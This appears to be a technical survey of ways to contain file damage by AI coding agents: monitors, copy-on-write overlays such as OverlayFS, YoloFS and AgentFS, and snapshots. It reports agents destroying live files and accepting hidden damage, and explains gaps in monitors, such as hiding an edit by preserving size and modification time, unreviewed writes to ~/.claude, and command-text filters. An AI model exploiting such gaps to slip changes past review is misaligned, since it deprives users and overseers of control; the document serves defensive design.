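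Blocking commands is practical in Caper because it keeps their changes away from the real files until the approver answers. Blocking a command adds about 1.5 seconds of processing, and allowing one adds about half a second, not counting the approver's time. A system without this staging should respond more mildly to the same signals.

### The cost of delay

A monitor that reacts after the fact loses files while it decides. If an alarm needs *k* deletions to fire, the process deletes *r* files a second and the response takes *d* seconds, the total loss is

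*k* + *r* × *d*

The junction script made 539 deletions a second, so with a reaction time of two seconds, about 1,080 files would have been lost on top of those that set off the alarm. *[Windows] Agent Shell* reports a faster case, in which the drive's change journal showed a peak of about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds, or 5,250 a second.

| Time to react | Files lost at 539 a second | Files lost at 5,250 a second |
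|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (automatic pause) | 54 | 525 |
| 2 seconds | 1,078 | 10,500 |
| 3.2 seconds (median decision time of Caper's approver) | 1,725 | 16,800 |
| 30 seconds (a user who has to read the question) | 16,170 | 157,500 |

Watching the screen therefore doesn't protect a user against a fast deletion. Lowering the cap from 100 files to 10 would save only 90 files, while cutting the reaction time from two seconds to a tenth of a second would save over 1,000 in the junction case. A monitor that can hold each deletion until it allows or blocks it, as a Windows minifilter can, limits the loss to *k*. If changes are staged separately from the real files, the delay adds waiting time but loses no data.

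The monitor also has to keep running when the agent does damage. In the Cursor case, the editor's file watcher shut down because the deletion had removed the folder it was watching. The monitor's program, log and settings should be outside the agent's reach, and the disappearance of a watched folder should trigger an alarm.

### Testing a threshold on clean sessions

A new rule should start in log-only mode, where a false alarm only adds a log entry. The tester sets the threshold using one group of sessions and counts false alarms in a later group. The tester would learn little by counting them in the first group, because a threshold set just above the highest value in those sessions cannot raise an alarm on any of them.

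Even a perfect result in the second group leaves some uncertainty. If each clean session has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm, and the sessions are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 300 sessions produce no false alarms, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A developer who runs 20 sessions a day could reach 300 in 15 days, but a 1% rate would still mean a false alarm every five days on average. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one false alarm and 6.3/*n* with two.

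*n* has to be the number of independent sessions. Chen and colleagues warn that their 60 clean test runs, three for each of 20 tasks, are not all independent. If a detector had raised no alarm on them, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be 5% if all 60 runs were independent, but about 14% if each task's three runs counted as only one. Many sessions on the same project pose a similar problem.

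A low false-positive rate is also useless if the rule never fires. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a general safety classifier called Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 102 dangerous commands and none of the 102 safe twins. By the 3/*n* rule, its false-positive rate is below about 3% if the twins are independent, although they come from only 13 projects.

The tester therefore needs harmful cases too, and can create them in a disposable copy of a project by replacing a source file with a stub, resetting a configuration file or running a cleanup script over a folder that contains a junction. The same formula applies to misses, so if the rule detects all of 20 independent cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The tester should repeat both tests after any update to the model or the harness, because an update can change how an agent writes files.

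## Hold changes in a copy-on-write overlay until they are accepted

An alarm partway through a deletion comes too late to save the files already deleted. An overlay keeps the original files until someone accepts the changes, so the user or a second model can take minutes or hours to judge them, but programs outside the overlay can't use the agent's work until then.

### How OverlayFS builds its view

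Container software such as Docker relies on OverlayFS, the overlay built into the Linux kernel. *Overlay Filesystem*, Brown's kernel documentation, describes how it joins two folder trees. The lower tree contains the real files, and OverlayFS never writes to it. The upper tree starts empty and receives every change. The agent works in a third folder, the merged directory, where both trees appear as one. The command `mount -t overlay overlay -o lowerdir=/project,upperdir=/upper,workdir=/work /merged` sets this up, with `workdir` as scratch space for OverlayFS.

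When a program opens `/merged/prices.csv`, OverlayFS gives it the file from the upper tree if there is one and the file from the lower tree otherwise. If both trees have a folder with the same name, OverlayFS merges the two lists of names, so a folder with 40 files in the lower tree and two new ones in the upper tree appears to hold 42.

Reading a file changes neither tree. When a program first opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS copies the whole file to the upper tree, creating any missing parent folders and keeping the file's owner, permissions and modification time. The program then writes to the copy. Because OverlayFS makes the copy when the file is opened, a program that opens a file for writing but changes nothing still leaves a copy in the upper tree. A tool that lists the agent's changes should therefore compare contents instead of reporting every file it finds there.

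To delete a lower file without changing the lower tree, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree under the file's name. The whiteout hides both the lower file and itself from the merged view.

OverlayFS also needs a marker for folders that replace deleted ones. Suppose an agent deletes a `build` folder with 300 files and creates a new `build` with one file. Without a marker, OverlayFS would merge the two folders and the 300 files would reappear. OverlayFS therefore marks the new folder as opaque and ignores any lower folder of the same name.

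### One session from first write to commit

Suppose an agent working in a project adds a row to `prices.csv`, deletes `notes.txt` and renames `report.md` to `summary.md`.

| After | Lower tree (real files) | Upper tree | Merged view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `prices.csv`, `notes.txt`, `report.md` | Empty | `prices.csv`, `notes.txt`, `report.md` |
| Write | Unchanged | New `prices.csv` | New `prices.csv`, `notes.txt`, `report.md` |
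| Delete | Unchanged | New `prices.csv`, whiteout for `notes.txt` | New `prices.csv`, `report.md` |
| Rename | Unchanged | New `prices.csv`, whiteouts for `notes.txt` and `report.md`, full copy of the report as `summary.md` | New `prices.csv`, `summary.md` |

To abort, the user unmounts the overlay and empties the upper tree. The project still contains the three original files. A commit has to make the real folder match the merged view by replacing `prices.csv`, deleting `notes.txt` and `report.md`, and adding `summary.md`.

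Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that OverlayFS has no command for committing changes to the real folder, so the user needs a script. Their filesystem, BranchFS, applies deletions first and then copies the changed files. This order works even if the agent has replaced a folder with a file of the same name, since the folder has to be removed before a file can take its name. But if the agent has renamed a report and the computer crashes between the two steps, the report is missing from the real folder under both its old and new names. Its contents are still in the upper tree, so a commit script should keep that tree until it has checked every file, and the script should be safe to run again from the beginning.

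The script also has to handle the markers. If it copied only ordinary files, it would leave `notes.txt` in place and mix the 300 old build files with the new one.

### Where a plain overlay falls short

OverlayFS copied the whole report just to rename it. The extra time and space are negligible for a text file, but renaming a 10 GB video would take at least 20 seconds on the disk that Zhong and colleagues used, which read uncached data at 0.5 GB a second. The copy would also take up another 10 GB. Adding one row to a 10 GB database would take the same time and space.

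By default, OverlayFS refuses to rename a folder from the lower tree and returns the same error programs get when they try to move something to another disk. The `mv` command then copies the whole folder and deletes the original. The `redirect_dir` option avoids this by recording where the folder came from, but it doesn't help with single files. Hard links, which are two names for one file, can also break. Unless another option is on, copying the file up under one name separates it from the other, so later changes no longer appear under both.

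The upper tree also contains only the combined result of the agent's changes. If one command writes a good function and a later command replaces it with a stub, only the stub is left. An abort wouldn't bring the function back, because it restores the files to their state before the session. A user could freeze the upper tree after each command and put a new one on top, but the growing stack slows down file lookups.

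OverlayFS's most serious weakness is that it protects only files reached through the merged directory. An agent that runs in `/merged` can still write to `~/.bashrc`, or to `/project` by its real path, and those changes take effect immediately. The system that starts the agent therefore has to hide the real project from it and make everything outside the overlay read-only, which breaks package managers and other programs that need to write there.

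### When the user edits the same file

People often keep working while an agent runs. Suppose the agent opens `prices.csv` for writing at 10:05, the user corrects a price in the real file at 10:20, and the user commits the agent's changes at 10:40. The agent's version is based on the 10:05 copy, so a simple commit script overwrites the correction without warning. If the agent had deleted the file instead, the commit would delete the user's corrected version.

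OverlayFS doesn't help here. According to Brown, users must not change the lower tree while the overlay is mounted. If they do, the kernel won't crash, but the overlay's behavior is undefined. A commit script therefore has to unmount the overlay before it writes to the real files.

The simplest way to detect a conflict is to save a hash of each real file when the agent first changes or deletes it, then compare that hash with the file's current one before the commit. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a workspace for agents that handle office documents. The workspace stores such a hash with every proposed operation and identifies conflicts before committing. Comparing hashes can show that the user has changed the file, but merging the user's edits with the agent's also requires the file's old contents.

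*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) keeps a baseline copy of the project from the start of the session. Before a commit, it compares the baseline, the live file and the agent's version of each file. If the live file still matches the baseline, the agent's version can replace it. If the live file and the agent's version have both changed, the system attempts a three-way merge. For example, if the user corrected row 12 and the agent added row 101, the merged file gets both edits. If both changed row 12, the merge stops and reports a conflict. The system checks every file in the commit before it changes any real one, so a conflict in the last file doesn't leave the commit partly applied.

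Edits to different lines can still be incompatible. The user might rename a function at the top of a file while the agent adds a call to the old name at the bottom. The merge succeeds, but the program no longer runs. Zhao's system can run a test command on the merged result before it reaches the real files. In Zhao's own tests, the system caught all ten conflicts between edits to the same lines and all ten between edits to different lines. With only ten cases of each kind, the miss rate for each could still be as high as 26%, and the system can catch conflicts between different lines only if the test command runs the broken code. Images and most spreadsheet formats can't be merged by line, so the user has to choose a version.

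Zhao's system took 542 milliseconds to find the changes in a project of 1,000 files when it read every file three times. Skipping files whose size and modification time had not changed cut this to 7 milliseconds. An agent could hide an edit from this check by keeping the file's size the same and restoring its old modification time. The system would then leave the edit out of the commit, so the real file would stay as it was.

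Wang and Zheng's BranchFS avoids merging. It makes the parent folder read-only while any branch is open, and when several agents try different solutions in parallel, the first commit invalidates the other branches. This suits an agent that tries three fixes and keeps the one that passes the tests, but it works much less well for a user, who would have to stop editing the project until the agent finished. According to *TClone* (2026), existing agent environments lack a controlled way to merge an agent's work with a person's simultaneous edits. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

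### YoloFS separates contents from names

YoloFS avoids OverlayFS's costly renames by storing a file's contents separately from its path. Zhong and colleagues use three structures. The flat file store is a single folder that contains every new or changed file under a number instead of a name. The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, maps each changed path to a numbered file, to a file in its original location, or to nothing. The session journal is a file on disk to which YoloFS adds a line whenever the override tree changes. The three changes from the earlier example look like this, in simplified form:

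| Change | Session journal | Override tree |
|---|---|---|
| Add a row to `prices.csv` | Stage `prices.csv` as file 1 | `prices.csv` → stored file 1 |
| Delete `notes.txt` | Delete `notes.txt` | `notes.txt` → nothing |
| Rename `report.md` to `summary.md` | Rename `report.md` to `summary.md` | `summary.md` → original `report.md`, and `report.md` → nothing |

Renaming the report copies no data, regardless of its size. Editing part of a large file still takes a lot of time and disk space, because YoloFS copies the whole file into the store when a program opens it for writing.

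To commit, YoloFS replays the journal to rebuild the override tree, then puts each path into its final state. It moves stored file 1 into place as `prices.csv`, deletes `notes.txt` and renames the real report. If the agent has swapped the names of two files, YoloFS first moves them to temporary names so that neither overwrites the other. To abort, YoloFS clears the store, the journal and the tree. After a crash, the journal and the stored files are still on disk, so YoloFS can rebuild the session.

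YoloFS covers the whole root filesystem, so it also stages changes to the home directory and system files. The agent can't commit its own changes because the kernel rejects commit requests from any process running inside YoloFS. YoloFS protects `.git` like any other folder. According to its *Design and implementation*, the user can recover even when the agent has damaged the version history. The main practical drawback is that YoloFS is a research system that needs its own kernel module and supports only Linux 6.8 and 7.0.

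### AgentFS keeps the changes in a database

AgentFS, from the database company Turso, is an overlay whose writable layer is a single SQLite database file. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes separate tables for names and contents, with deletions stored as whiteouts. As in OverlayFS, a rename deletes the old file and creates a new one, and the first write to a file copies the whole file, so changing one byte of a 2 GB file adds 2 GB to the database. Turso gives the example of a 10 GB project where 1 MB of changes adds only about 1 MB, which is true only if the changed files are small.

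Because AgentFS stores the changes in a database, a monitor can query the file operations with SQL, and, as Turso points out, copying one file saves the state of the whole session. AgentFS also runs without a kernel module of its own. On Linux it uses FUSE, an interface that lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem, and on macOS it runs a small network file server on the user's computer.

The overlay covers only the folder where the user starts the agent. According to Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, most other paths are read-only, but an agent can write directly to `~/.claude`, `~/.local` and `~/.npm`, among others. Claude Code keeps user-wide instructions and settings in `~/.claude`, so harmful changes to them take effect without review. An option listed in Turso's *CLI Reference* turns off these default permissions, though programs that need the folders may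 then fail.

The same reference lists commands to display the changes but none to commit them, so the user copies the accepted files to the real folder by hand or with a script. To abort, the user deletes the session's database. Turso's *Agentic Coding* instead recommends that the agent save its work to a new Git branch and upload it to a server, where the user reviews it before merging. Developers already know this procedure, and Git can merge the branch with other people's work. But the branch leaves out files that Git ignores, and the agent uploads it before the user has reviewed it.

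### The inverse overlay writes to the real files

All these overlays hide the agent's changes from programs that run outside them. A browser or development server that reads the real folder gets the old version until the changes are committed. To see them earlier, a program must also run inside the overlay. In AgentFS, for example, the user can join the session from a second terminal.

With an ordinary overlay, the user has to commit changes before other programs can use them, and committing gives up the ability to undo them. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a command shell that takes instructions in plain language, considers this a serious flaw because a user may not discover a mistake until days later, after using the result for other work.

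Their solution is an inverse overlay, which writes the new version to the real file and saves the old version in a separate layer. In the earlier example, the real folder would immediately contain the new `prices.csv` and `summary.md`, while the layer would keep the old `prices.csv`, `notes.txt` and enough information to reverse the rename. Aborting restores the old versions, and committing deletes them. The system could commit the oldest operations automatically when space runs low. The layers don't slow down file lookups, because programs read the real files directly. ShieldFS uses a similar approach against ransomware.

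The user can also undo one operation and keep later ones, or restore only some files. Either choice can create conflicts too. If an agent changed `prices.csv` on Monday and the user edited it on Tuesday, undoing Monday's operation would discard Tuesday's edit. Gyawali and colleagues suggest storing a version number with each file, so the system can ask the user before discarding a later edit. The system could not tell from version numbers that a program installed on Tuesday depends on a library installed on Monday.

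The inverse overlay does not isolate the agent's changes, so a harmful change reaches the real files at once. A development server may crash or a cloud-storage program may upload the damaged version before anyone undoes it. The old versions also need protection from the agent, or it could delete them along with the originals. Gyawali and colleagues describe the design but have not published measurements of it.

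| Design | New contents | When other programs see them | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverlayFS | Upper tree | After the commit | Script that applies files and whiteouts | Empty the upper tree |
| YoloFS | Flat file store | After the commit | Command that only the user can run | Clear the store and journal |
| AgentFS | SQLite database | After the commit, or by joining the session | Manual copy, script or Git branch | Delete the database |
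| Inverse overlay | Real files | Immediately | Delete the saved old versions | Restore the old versions |

Zhao's system gives the agent its own clone of the project instead of joining two trees. The clone is an ordinary folder, so renaming a file in it takes no extra work. On filesystems that support sharing, such as Apple's APFS, the clone shares its data with the original until one of them changes. Zhao's system cloned 1,000 files, 78 MB in all, in 6.3 milliseconds on APFS. On Ext4, the usual Linux filesystem, it has to copy the data, which took 35 milliseconds. That copying takes more time and space as the project grows.

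### What staging costs in speed

The write speeds given earlier for YoloFS and BranchFS come from a test by Zhong and colleagues that also covered reading and OverlayFS. The 1 GB file was already in the staging area, and each request read or wrote 4 KB. The table compares the results with Ext4. "Cached" means the data was already in memory.

| Operation | Ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
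| Sequential read from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read, cached | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read, cached | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

The extra layer hardly matters when data comes from the disk, because the disk is so slow. The differences appear when the data is in memory, as it often is when an agent repeatedly builds and tests the same project. The test doesn't measure the initial copying of a file into the staging area, which can take far longer than the writes that follow. BranchFS was more than 20 times slower than the others at operations such as renaming and listing files. In their own measurements of different steps, Wang and Zheng report that BranchFS creates a branch in under 350 microseconds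 and commits small changes in under a millisecond, but neither figure predicts the speed of a build.

Zhong and colleagues ran a Linux kernel workflow that is closer to an agent's work. YoloFS took about as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 changed files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to the first build, which normally takes 20 seconds, and then failed because of a bug.

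The 18% loss includes the overhead of remounting OverlayFS for each snapshot, which the researchers did to make it imitate YoloFS. An overlay that only held changes for a final commit would probably lose less. The researchers were also testing their own system, on a single machine with a fairly slow disk. The results are still encouraging, because the slowdown from either kernel filesystem was negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

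### What the reviewer sees

Staging lets the user reject harmful changes, but only if they recognise them. Zhong and colleagues show what their `yolo review` command would print after a malicious script had run. It lists the user's SSH key file as modified (the added line is the attacker's key), an audit log as deleted, and the script itself as renamed to `~/.bashrc`. It also lists any file accesses that YoloFS blocked. A user could hardly miss the problem in a list of three lines, even if the agent had described the command as a routine update.

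AgentFS shows less detail. In an example from the guide for Swival, a coding agent, the output is one line per file, such as `M f /src/main.py` for a modified file. A user can spot an unexpected deletion this way, but not that a 14,000-byte file has become a stub. The guide recommends opening a shell inside the session, running the tests there and then copying back only the files the user wants. Copying individual files limits the damage but can leave the project with new code and its old configuration.

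Some files deserve a closer look because they contain commands that will run later, outside the overlay. Zhao's system has special guards at commit for Git hooks, `Makefile`, `package.json` and several similar files. A harmful line in a `Makefile` does nothing to the real files while it is staged, but once the user accepts it, the next `make` runs it with the user's full privileges.

Reviewing changes once at the end also means fewer interruptions. Zhao calculates that, across 52 recorded sessions, a list of permitted commands would have required approval for 28.5% of tool calls, compared with 1.1% for Aegis OS. That is about 154 approval requests per session compared with six. But each remaining request can cover hundreds of changes, and a user can grant a time-limited lease that allows commits without approval.

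A long list of changes makes the review almost worthless. At one second per file, a user would need nearly 28 hours to check the 100,000 files in the kernel test. Hardly anyone would do that, and if the user pressed "accept" without reading the list, the changes would be on the real disk 3.5 seconds later.

The reviewing tool should therefore shorten the list before a person reads it. *StagedWorkspace* leaves certain generated files out of its journal and recreates them after the commit. A coding system could do the same with build output, which would remove most of the 100,000 files. It could then group the rest by folder and list any signs of data loss, such as missing files, first. Nobody appears to have tested how much harm people catch when changes are grouped this way.

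Zhong and colleagues did not test this with people either. Claude Code accepted hidden damage in three tasks, which they count as "user-correctable" because the changes were still staged. No user reviewed those changes, so the study shows that a user could have rejected them, but not how likely that was. A user would probably notice the missing source folder in *deploy* because the project is so small, but the new settings in *install* and *config-fix* would be much easier to accept.

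### The junction case in an overlay

An overlay might have saved the developer's 48,218 live files, depending on where the junctions led. The case happened on Windows, where none of these systems runs directly, but symbolic links on Linux pose the same problem.

If the overlay had covered only the mirror, deleting `mirror/data/2019.csv` would have followed the link to `project/data`, outside the overlay, and removed the real file. The upper tree would have had no record of the deletion, so the review would not have shown it and an abort would not have restored the file.

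An overlay of the whole project is safer, but only if it appears to the agent at the project's usual path. If the merged directory is at `/merged` instead, a link inside it to `/project/data` leads to the live files, even though the overlay includes its own view of that folder. AgentFS avoids this by placing its overlay on top of the working folder, so `/project/data` leads to the protected view. If a link leads outside that folder, the deletion usually fails because the target is read-only, but it succeeds if the target is in a folder the agent may write to directly. YoloFS would stage the deletion in either case because it covers the whole root filesystem. An inverse overlay would have let the script delete the live files but kept the old versions, if it covered the folder the link led to.

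If the overlay had covered the live project, the script would still have run for 103 seconds and reported 55,550 deletions, but the live files would have survived. The developer would then have had to spot the mistake when reviewing the changes. A list of 55,550 paths under `mirror` would have looked like the cleanup they had asked for. Totals by resolved path would have made the mistake obvious, by showing 7,332 deletions in the mirror and 48,218 in the live project. Aborting would have kept every live file, but it would also have discarded the ten successful repairs if the agent had made them in the same session.

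## Take snapshots that can undo a single command

In the junction case, a snapshot taken just before the cleanup script ran would have let the developer undo the deletion and keep the ten repairs. How much a snapshot helps depends on when the system takes it and how much of the computer it includes.

### When to save

A system can save files before each edit, before and after each command, once per turn, or once per session. A "turn" can mean one exchange between the model and the harness, or everything the agent does in response to one user message. In the second case, a turn may include dozens of commands.

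Restoring a snapshot discards the good work since the recovery point. Suppose a system takes a snapshot before every *k*th command, and the user notices the harm *d* commands after it happened. If the harmful command is equally likely to fall anywhere between two snapshots, the average number of good commands lost is

(*k* − 1)/2 + *d*

In an example for its evaluation software Inspect, UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) saves a checkpoint every three turns. If harm is noticed at once, restoring the last checkpoint before it discards one good turn on average, compared with 24.5 if checkpoints are 50 turns apart. If nobody notices for 40 turns, saving a checkpoint every turn instead of every three only reduces the average loss from 41 turns to 40. Frequent snapshots therefore help most when a person or another program checks the changes after each command.

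If the user and the agent share a folder, a snapshot taken immediately before each command makes it possible to undo that command without losing the user's earlier edits. Using a snapshot from the end of command 7 to undo command 8 would also discard anything the user typed between the two commands. A second snapshot right after each command makes it possible to list what changed while it ran.

Snapshots scheduled around commands cannot undo only part of a command. Going back to the start of the cleanup script would have restored the 7,332 mirror files that the developer wanted to delete as well as the 48,218 live ones. That would have been a minor drawback here, but undoing an eight-hour data-processing job because it deleted one wrong file in its last minute would lose eight hours of work.

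### What to save

Saving only the files that a tool is about to change uses the fewest resources. Saving a whole folder also covers changes that nobody predicted, and saving the whole disk covers changes outside the project. A system can also save the memory of running programs, so that they resume from the same moment as the files.

Dong and colleagues, who built the DeltaBox sandbox, compare typical times for several methods. A Git worktree is a separate working copy of a repository. LVM is a Linux tool for managing disk volumes, and Firecracker runs small virtual machines.

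| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Files |
| Full copy of the folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Files |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Files |
| Firecracker snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Memory |
| E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Files and memory |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Files and memory |

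The last two rows are averages that Dong and colleagues measured on their own workload, and the other rows are rough ranges. A delay of one second per command adds more than three minutes of waiting over 200 commands.

### Checkpoints inside the harness

Claude Code can itself back up a file before its Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool changes it, according to *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code. Each user message becomes a restore point. Rewinding to a message returns modified files to their contents at that point and deletes files that those tools have created since. A user who asks for a refactoring in one message and tests in the next can undo the tests and keep the refactoring.

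The feature doesn't track changes made by shell commands. Anthropic gives `sed -i` and `echo > file.txt` as examples. So in the mirror case, the checkpoint would have contained none of the 48,218 live files except any the agent had already edited with a built-in tool.

Changing the same file with both shell commands and built-in tools can also spoil a backup. Suppose `sed -i` damages `config.json` and the agent then corrects one line with the Edit tool. If this is the first time a built-in tool has changed the file, the backup contains the damage, and rewinding restores the damaged version.

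Rewinding leaves the conversation as it was, so the model still has a record of edits that no longer exist on disk. It may then call a function that the rewind removed. The user should tell the agent about the rewind before asking for more work.

### Shadow Git repositories

A shadow repository is a second Git repository, outside the project, that the harness uses for its own snapshots. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, keeps a single one for all projects under `~/.hermes` and doesn't touch the project's own `.git`. Git stores identical contents only once, so 20 checkpoints of an unchanged file don't create 20 copies.

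Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says checkpoints are off by default because most users never restore anything and the store can become large. When a user turns them on, Hermes takes a checkpoint before its own file tools make a change and before shell commands it recognises as destructive, including `rm`, `mv`, `cp`, `sed -i`, `truncate`, output redirects and `git reset`. It takes at most one checkpoint per folder per turn, so if three destructive commands run in one turn, a restore undoes all three.

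This covers far more than Claude Code's checkpoints, but the trigger has the same weakness as any filter on command text. The list doesn't include `python cleanup.py` or `find -delete`. An agent that writes `cleanup.py` with a file tool triggers a checkpoint before the script exists, which may happen to help, but running the script a day later doesn't trigger another.

Hermes also skips a good deal:

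- files over 10 MB, and folders with more than 50,000 files
- the root folder, the home folder and any folder that contains the home folder
- `node_modules`, `build` and similar folders that tools can usually recreate
- the contents of Git repositories nested inside the project
- files inside a container, when the agent's commands run there

Several of these limits could have mattered in the mirror case. The mirror and the live files totalled 55,550, which is over the file-count limit if they were in one folder and Hermes counted them all. The project analyses historical stock-options data, so it may well have had files over 10 MB. Because Git doesn't store a folder named `.git` inside another repository, the checkpoint could have restored the developer's working files but not the project's own version history.

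If Hermes fails to take a checkpoint, the command runs anyway. This keeps the agent working, but the user may not discover that the snapshot is missing until they need it. A stricter system would block a destructive command until the snapshot was complete.

By default, a restore keeps the user's own edits. Hermes records the hash of each file that its file tools write, and a restore skips any file whose current contents don't match the last recorded hash. But the record doesn't include writes made by shell commands, so by this rule Hermes would mistake a file that the agent damaged with `sed -i` for one the user had edited, and skip it. The `--all` option restores such files too, but overwrites the user's edits. The output lists the skipped files, so the user can restore the damaged ones individually.

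### Btrfs and ZFS snapshots

Btrfs and ZFS are copy-on-write filesystems with built-in snapshots. A snapshot keeps the current pointers to data blocks, so the filesystem doesn't need to copy any files. It also doesn't need to know which command will run next, so a snapshot covers `python cleanup.py` just as well as `rm`. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team from Caper's, measured how long ZFS snapshots took. A snapshot took 11.8 milliseconds after a 100 MB change, and 21.8 milliseconds in the slowest of the study's four tests.

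Snapshots this fast are practical to take before every command, but restoring a whole folder can also undo the user's work, because the filesystem doesn't separate the agent's changes from anyone else's. If the agent deletes a file at 10:30 and the user rolls the folder back to 10:00, the file returns but the user loses half an hour of their own writing. Copying only the deleted file out of the snapshot avoids this, but the user has to know which files the agent changed. An event record with process information would list them.

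Zhong and colleagues also object that snapshots cover only the parts of the disk that someone selected in advance. Their other objection is that existing files have to move to a disk formatted with Btrfs or ZFS, which few developers will reformat a laptop to do.

*Planarian*, a system for managing agents' state, reduces the mixing by giving each agent a separate container whose root filesystem is on ZFS. According to *Planarian* (2026), the system saves only what is inside the container. A rollback therefore affects only that container and doesn't undo the user's writes, as long as the user makes them elsewhere.

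### Snapshots and travel in YoloFS

YoloFS, which runs on top of an ordinary Linux filesystem, takes a snapshot after each command by default. Its snapshots use the same session journal and numbered file store as its staging. To take a snapshot, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and raises a counter called the generation by one, without copying any file contents at that moment.

YoloFS labels each stored file with the generation in which it created the file. If a program opens the file for writing in a later generation, YoloFS makes a new stored file and leaves the old one unchanged. The journal entries between two markers form a segment, which by default contains the changes made by one command.

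Restoring an earlier state is called travel. YoloFS adds a travel marker to the journal and replays the segments that lead to the chosen state. In the following example, the second command replaces `prices.csv` with a stub, and the agent undoes the change.

| Step | Added to the journal | `prices.csv` leads to | Segments in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command 1 adds a row | Stage as file 1, snapshot marker 1 | File 1 | 0 |
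| Command 2 writes a stub | Stage as file 2, snapshot marker 2 | File 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Agent travels to marker 1 | Travel marker 3 | File 1 | 0 |
| Command 3 adds another row | Stage as file 3, snapshot marker 4 | File 3 | 0 and 3 |

After the last step, the stub is still in the store as file 2 and segment 1 is still in the journal, although neither affects the current files. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to keep this abandoned history so that the user can still examine the stub, and the agent can travel forward to marker 2 if undoing the command was a mistake. A ZFS rollback, by contrast, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. Keeping the abandoned versions takes up disk space.

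Each journal entry also records what the path led to before the change, so YoloFS can list the effects of one command from that command's segment, without replaying the session from the start. This list allowed Claude Code to notice hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks.

Stacking OverlayFS layers to imitate these snapshots doesn't scale. Zhong and colleagues repeatedly overwrote the same ten files and took a snapshot each time. OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the mount options that list its layers exceeded the kernel's length limit. Creating new files and reading untouched ones also became slower as layers accumulated. These operations did not slow down in YoloFS, where the kernel holds only the current state and never searches old snapshots, but committing still takes longer as snapshots accumulate.

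Fifty snapshots is too few for many sessions. Wu and colleagues report an expected 117 turns per task in one set of recorded terminal tasks.

### When restoring the files isn't enough

A running program may keep using data it read before the restore. Suppose a harmful command changes `config.json` and restarts a development server, which reads the new settings into memory. Restoring `config.json` doesn't affect the server until it restarts, and if the server saves its settings on exit, it overwrites the restored file with the changed settings.

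Restoring a file that a program has open can also lose or corrupt data. On Linux, the program keeps using the file it opened, even if another file takes its name. If a restore replaces `app.log` with an older copy, the server keeps writing to the replaced file, which no longer has a name, and the new entries are lost when the server exits. Restoring a database file is more dangerous because the database may combine old data from the restored file with newer data in memory and write the mixture to disk.

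Restoring files also can't undo every effect of a command. In one terminal task that Wu and colleagues examined, the agent started QEMU, a program that emulates a computer. A QEMU process then kept a network port occupied despite repeated attempts to kill it, and restoring files would not have freed the port.

The simplest solution is to stop every process the command started or changed, restore the files and restart the programs. This is usually enough for a development server. It works poorly for a program that has spent two hours loading data, so a system can also save such a program's memory. CRIU, a Linux tool, writes a process's memory and a description of its open files to disk, and can later recreate the process from them. *Planarian* combines CRIU with its ZFS snapshots.

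A virtual machine can save everything inside it at once. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that E2B briefly pauses the sandbox while it saves the files, memory and running processes. The paper also warns that saving more of the state doesn't guarantee a safe restore, partly because some designs restore parts of the state separately. For example, restoring a process from 10:00 with files from 10:05 can be worse than having the process stop.

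### DeltaBox switches layers under a running agent

Ordinary OverlayFS fixes its layers when the user mounts it. Changing them means unmounting the overlay, which fails while the agent or one of its tools has a file open. In DeltaBox, Dong and colleagues modified OverlayFS so that it can switch layers while programs keep running. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current writable layer and puts an empty one on top. To restore them, it selects the frozen layers that belonged to the saved state and adds a new empty layer. The switch takes 0.19 milliseconds during a restore. DeltaBox doesn't pass the layers through the mount options, so it avoids the limit of about 50 snapshots. The researchers found that stacks worked up to OverlayFS's maximum of 500 layers.

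When the kernel looks up an open file, it records the number of the latest layer switch. If a program uses the file after another switch, the kernel finds the right version in the new layers. A program that writes to a file it opened before the switch therefore changes a copy in the current layer, not the saved version. If the file existed only in the discarded layer, the program can keep using a copy that has no name, but the file doesn't reappear in the folder.

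DeltaBox saves memory with a fork, the standard Linux operation that duplicates a process. The copy shares its memory with the original until one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the copy as a template and uses CRIU in the background to write to disk the changes since the last save. To restore, DeltaBox forks the template, or reads the CRIU data if it has removed the template to free memory. If the agent has several threads or child processes, DeltaBox always uses the CRIU data.

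DeltaBox saves a snapshot in 10.83 milliseconds on average while the agent waits for its model, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds with a template and 9.29 without one. In replays of 12 recorded runs, saving and restoring added 1% to 2% to the time that the model and its actions took, compared with 64% to 86% for E2B.

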